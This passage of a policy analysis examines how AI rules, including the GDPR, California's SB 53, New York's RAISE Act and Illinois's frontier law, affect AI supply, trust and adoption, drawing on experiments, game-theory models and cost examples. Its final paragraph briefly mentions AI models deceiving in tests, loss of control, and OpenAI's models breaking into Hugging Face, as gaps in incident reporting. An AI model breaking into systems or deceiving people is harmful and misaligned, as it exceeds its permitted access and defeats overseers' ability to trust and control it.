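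Some rules, such as the AI Act's transparency requirements, could lower trust. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Another experiment, on advertisements, found both positive and negative effects. Labeling may still be worthwhile, since people can't judge what they don't know about, but it is an unreliable way to increase AI use.

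### Removing bad systems and labelling good ones

In an experiment on AI as a market for lemons, Erlei and colleagues observed people's choices instead of asking about them. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, either alone or using one of ten AI systems, and earned about ten cents for each correct answer. The decisions involved skin images that might show cancer, loan applications and hotel reviews. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, the lemons, 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

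Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. The label was only partly informative, because a third of the lemons also had a high score. The table shows how often a participant could expect to be right by picking a system at random or by picking one with a high score. The last column combines the two groups, using the number of decisions the researchers recorded.

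| Lemons among the ten systems | Right, picking at random | Right, using the label | Decisions people actually gave to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

With three lemons, people would have done best by always using AI, and with nine, by avoiding it. The label helped them choose better systems but did not improve how often they used one. With the label, people got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the label made no clear difference.

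Complete information raised AI use to 58% of decisions, compared with a third in the other groups, even though the fully informed participants also faced nine low-quality systems and only one good one. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust kept these participants from using the good system every time, but the experiment can't determine which.

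The experiment suggests that a rule giving people a rough label may improve which AI systems they use without increasing how much they use them. A rule that removes bad systems from the market may increase use even if nobody has heard of the rule, since people used AI for almost twice as many decisions when there were three bad systems as when there were nine. But the participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right. People who have to wait years to discover that a loan decision or diagnosis was wrong would respond to better quality much more slowly.

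### When users can't judge the regulator

The game-theory model in *Trust AI Regulation?* explains why a strict law may not be enough to make AI safe. Regulators in the model receive money when people adopt AI. For example, a regulator might receive 3 for each adopted product and spend 1 on enforcing the rules. If users can't tell which regulators are diligent, a diligent one keeps 2 and one that cuts corners keeps 3, so others copy the corner-cutters. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, however large the fine, because nobody imposes it. Users keep using AI if an unsafe system is still better than none, and otherwise stop.

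In the model, if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, a diligent regulator still gets a payoff of 2, but a lax one gets nothing. This gives regulators a reason to be diligent, so developers face real fines and invest in safety. The model's other solution is for governments to reward good regulators, which can work even if users can't judge regulators.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to people who use the same product many times. It defines trust as checking less often, which saves users time but makes it easier for developers to cheat. Suppose a developer earns 4 per use and making the product safe costs 1, so a safe developer keeps 3. If the fine for an unsafe product is only 0.5 and users never check, an unsafe developer keeps 3.5. If users check and leave after one bad experience, the unsafe developer earns 3.5 once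 and then nothing.

Checking alone doesn't keep products safe. Once every developer is safe, users see no reason to check and stop, so unsafe developers can profit again. A fine above 1 prevents this. Fines alone aren't enough either, because a developer with no customers only loses money by making its product safe. Some users have to try products and drop the bad ones before safety becomes profitable. In the model, AI is therefore safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking is easy enough that users do it at least occasionally.

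Both models depend on users learning something about quality, but people may be poor judges of regulators. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports Pew survey findings that 55% of people have at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, and 53% have at least some trust in the EU to do so. However, most people in the Melbourne study did not know of any AI rules. Romanians were also more likely than Danes to think existing safeguards were adequate (47% versus 36%), although the two countries share most of their technology law.

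Even frequent feedback may not be enough for people to judge risk accurately. Participants in the lemons experiment saw the result of all 30 of their decisions, yet they overestimated the share of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. A regulator's failures are much harder to see, since most users learn of them only after something has gone wrong.

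## What the cases predict for AI safety laws

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The first, California's, took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to measure how such laws change the use of AI. For now, predictions have to be based on the effects of the older rules.

| Rule | Who pays | Do users see the protection? | Does it reveal quality? | Enforcement | Supply | Demand | Completed use |
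|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, apps and start-ups | Developers, small ones most | Partly | No | Weak at first | Fewer new apps and deals | Little sign of more trust | Less use of new apps, total unclear |
| GDPR, websites | Sites funded by advertising | Yes, consent notices | No | Almost none until late 2020 | Fewer vendors for a few months | No clear gain | Probably slightly lower |
| Privacy laws in California and Virginia | Businesses above a size threshold | Partly, opt-out controls | No | Regulators, some lawsuits | Higher costs for banks | More data sharing, size uncertain | More fintech mortgages |
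| Google's call-record ban, India | Lender and new applicants | Yes | No | Google can remove the app | Approvals down about a quarter | Applications up | Loans flat or slightly down |
| Limits on sharing hospital records | Hospitals | Rarely | No | State law | Not measured | Systems worth less to hospitals | Down about a quarter, later recovered |
| Consent before genetic tests | Hospitals | Yes, a form | No | State law | Fewer hospitals offer tests | Down | Down sharply |
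| Patient control of genetic results | Holders of the results | Yes | No | State law | No clear change | Up | Up, size uncertain |
| Trials of heart stents | Manufacturers and waiting patients | Doctors do | Yes | No approval, no sale | Fewer stents, later | Up | Up, in a model |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | OpenAI and its users | No | No | Immediate order | Gone for four weeks | Searches for ways round it | Down among analysts |

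Supply fell in most of these cases. Demand rose mainly where people encountered the protection while using the product, or where a test gave buyers information they could not get themselves. Enforcement also mattered, since websites started using trackers again once they saw that nobody was fining them. Researchers measured these effects in very different ways, so the table shows their direction more reliably than their size.

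### The laws as they stand

California's SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

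| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York uses the same two thresholds. It adopted the revenue threshold from California in an amendment that also cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison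 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The laws target catastrophic risks, which the Illinois and New York texts define as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the three states requires developers to get its approval before releasing a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to requiring a licence, because it bars large developers from operating in the state unless they have registered and paid a share of the regulator's costs.

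The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere. That would spread the laws' protection to other states, but it would leave researchers without a control group inside the US, the same problem they had with the GDPR.

### Proposals for testing and waiting periods

Newer proposals would let governments stop a model. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, its chief executive Dario Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

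- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its release or its internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it can help to build its successors.
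- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Massachusetts is close to requiring outside tests of AI. Its Senate passed the requirement in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, but the House version leaves it out, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord, which six AI firms signed at the White House in September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight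 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Why the GDPR's entry losses should not carry over

The GDPR applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google, and many of its costs are no lower for small firms. If a safety law cost every firm it covered $5 million a year for assessments, staff and an auditor, a firm that otherwise kept 15% of its revenue as profit would need about $33 million in annual revenue to break even.

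| Firm | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit without the law | Profit if the firm had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $2 million | 250% | $0.3 million | −$4.7 million |
| Growing firm | $50 million | 10% | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Developer at the threshold | $500 million | 1% | $75 million | $70 million |
| Large developer | $20 billion | 0.025% | $3 billion | $2.995 billion |

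A law that covered everyone would close the start-up and take two-thirds of the growing firm's profit. The frontier laws exempt both from the expensive duties, and the cost would barely affect the firms that do pay it. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model still has to publish a short report on it and report critical incidents, but few small firms can afford the computing power to train one.

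The frontier laws should therefore cause almost no loss of new firms. This prediction deserves the most confidence, though a lower threshold would weaken it slightly. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on research. The spending test could cover a well-funded new company before it has any customers. Even so, $5 million is only 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget.

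### How the costs could still reach users

Developers could pass the cost on to customers, as lenders seem to have done with the costs of California's privacy law. For the developer at the threshold, the cost in the example would add 1% to the price, or 20 cents to a $20 subscription. Outside testing might cost ten times as much as paperwork, but it would still add only about five cents for the largest developer in the table. Price rises are therefore very unlikely to reduce use noticeably.

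Delay is a more serious way for safety laws to reduce adoption. If a developer releases a model every six months and a waiting period adds 75 days to each cycle, users get about 2.8 new models in two years instead of four. This is the largest loss the wait could cause, because researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. Amodei's waiting period also restricts only the use of a model to improve later ones, so the developer could still sell it. The wait would probably slow progress, but its effect on use should be small as long as people have not exhausted what existing models can do. The prediction about use deserves only moderate confidence, because it rests on European delays that mostly changed whose chatbot people used, while a national rule would hold back every American developer at once.

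A power to block models could do more harm than the waiting period if nobody knows what a model must do to pass. In a critique of a proposal OpenAI published in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the organisations to assess models mostly do not exist yet. American medical regulators had a similar problem with the first device of each new kind, and approvals sped up after they published guidance. If the power to block models comes before the tests are settled, developers will probably hold back some products and investors will probably become more cautious.

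Liability is what affects firms that build on somebody else's model. New York's law gives injured people no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, and it lets a large developer argue that another party caused the harm, such as a small company that put the model into a medical product. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a comparable supply chain. In the early 1990s, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the company that had supplied the plastic, and suppliers began to refuse sales to implant makers. Inventors then filed far fewer patents on implants relative to other medical devices, while patents on the plastics did not change significantly. AI developers could similarly forbid medical or legal uses of their models rather than accept the risk. None of the three state laws requires them to do so, so this prediction is plausible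 but uncertain.

Rules on particular uses of AI are the most likely to repeat the product losses seen under the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit scoring depend on what the software is used for, so they can apply to a ten-person software company, and detailed standards are still missing. Some of these companies will probably drop their products or never launch them. It is hard to predict how many, because the GDPR studies never established how much of the fall in new apps the law caused.

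### Who would notice a safety framework?

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, linked the White House accord to a need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. A published framework is a poor way to build that confidence among consumers, because it is a long technical document about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, written by the company whose product it describes. Most people in the Melbourne survey knew of no AI rules, and reading about the GDPR did little to raise Germans' trust in technology firms.

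Consumers won't see much of what companies tell the state either. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. The public will get a yearly summary that names no company, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The frameworks will therefore probably have little effect on how much consumers use AI.

The frameworks may still be useful to policymakers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 produces evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The report adds that many governments will want to be confident that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow its release.

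Business and government buyers can respond to evidence that consumers ignore. A bank has staff who read security reports, and it may decide whether to sign a contract based on a supplier's audit. These buyers are more like the heart specialists who followed the stent trials than like people choosing an app. A credible audit could raise AI use among them, especially where legal or security departments are blocking it.

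The Illinois audit might not be that credible. Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which is little evidence of whether a model gives reliable answers about loans. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the findings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories also normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check their work. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

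Audits will probably increase business use more than frameworks increase consumer use, but the gain may be small unless someone other than the developer picks the auditor. Confidence is low because no case in the table tested this kind of audit.

### Is slower adoption a loss?

People who worry about regulation usually see slower adoption as a harm. The US government has opposed state laws on frontier AI partly out of concern about chilling effects, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The harm can be severe, since some newborns might have lived if hospitals had adopted electronic records sooner.

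The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 working paper, that adopting a new technology slowly can be better. In their model, the new technology is more productive than the old one, but it may cause a disaster that firms cannot fully undo by switching back. The longer no disaster occurs, the safer the technology looks, so the best path is to adopt it gradually.

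Suppose an industry would gain 10 a year for two years from using AI. There is a 10% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that would do 150 in damage. Everyone will know by the end of the first year whether the flaw exists, and if it does, the industry will stop using AI.

| Choice | Expected gain over two years | Expected damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 4 |
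| Wait a year | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is better here. If the flaw would do damage of only 50, adopting now gives 14 and waiting still gives 9, so industries where mistakes do little damage should adopt first. Firms will adopt too early if other people bear the damage. In this example, a firm that pays for a third of the harm sees a net gain of 14 from adopting at once. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a single tax on AI use in every industry helps but generally isn't enough, because industries differ in how much harm they can do. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, since there is more to lose.

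The weak point is the assumption that society learns by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that people often discover harms only by using a technology. In the example, an industry that waits a year and learns nothing faces the full risk of 15 for one year's gain of 10, a net loss of 5. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, particularly if people can reverse it.

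The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an industry can learn from a small trial. If a tenth of the industry adopts AI in the first year and that exposes the flaw, the expected result is 1 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is nearly as good as waiting for free information and twice as good as adopting everywhere at once. Whether delay is a loss therefore depends on what people learn during it. Time spent on outside testing and incident reports produces information, but the same time spent waiting for an understaffed regulator does not.

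The model also leaves out other countries. If China adopts at full speed, an American delay may reduce global risk only a little, so Amodei wants to combine a slower pace with strict controls on chip exports.

### What a serious accident would do to use

The safety laws could also protect adoption by preventing a disaster that would reduce it far more than the laws themselves do. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and none from September 2013 to August 2015. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the accident and the last of the other nine in 2023. No privacy law in the table reduced the use of a whole technology by a comparable amount.

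In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that the shutdown caused more deaths than the accident, because higher electricity prices led Japanese households to use less electricity in very cold weather. So an accident can push a government into a rule that does much more harm than the one that might have prevented the accident.

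Other accidents reduced use less than people tend to assume. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so the accident can't explain most of the decline in orders. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. By then its competitor Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Another study by Galasso and Luo, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that manufacturers developed more products that lowered the radiation dose after news in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients far too much. An accident seems to hurt a whole technology most when governments treat every producer as equally dangerous and users have a substitute.

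A safety rule increases total AI use if it prevents more lost use than it causes. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a rule lowers AI use by 1% for ten years, a total loss of a tenth of one year's use. An accident that cuts use by a third for three years would reduce total use by the equivalent of one full year. The rule would then increase total use if it lowered the chance of such an accident during the decade by more than ten percentage points, which would be a large reduction. If the rule lowers use by only 0.2%, as seems more likely for a law that covers a handful of rich companies, a reduction of just over two points is enough. Nobody knows whether SB 53 lowers the risk by that much, and this calculation leaves out the harm to people in the accident.

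Incident reporting is supposed to warn regulators before a serious accident. But under the New York and Illinois laws, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer might not have to report a similar event. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses. Unless the two states widen their definitions, they may not hear about the events leading up to the first serious AI accident before it happens.
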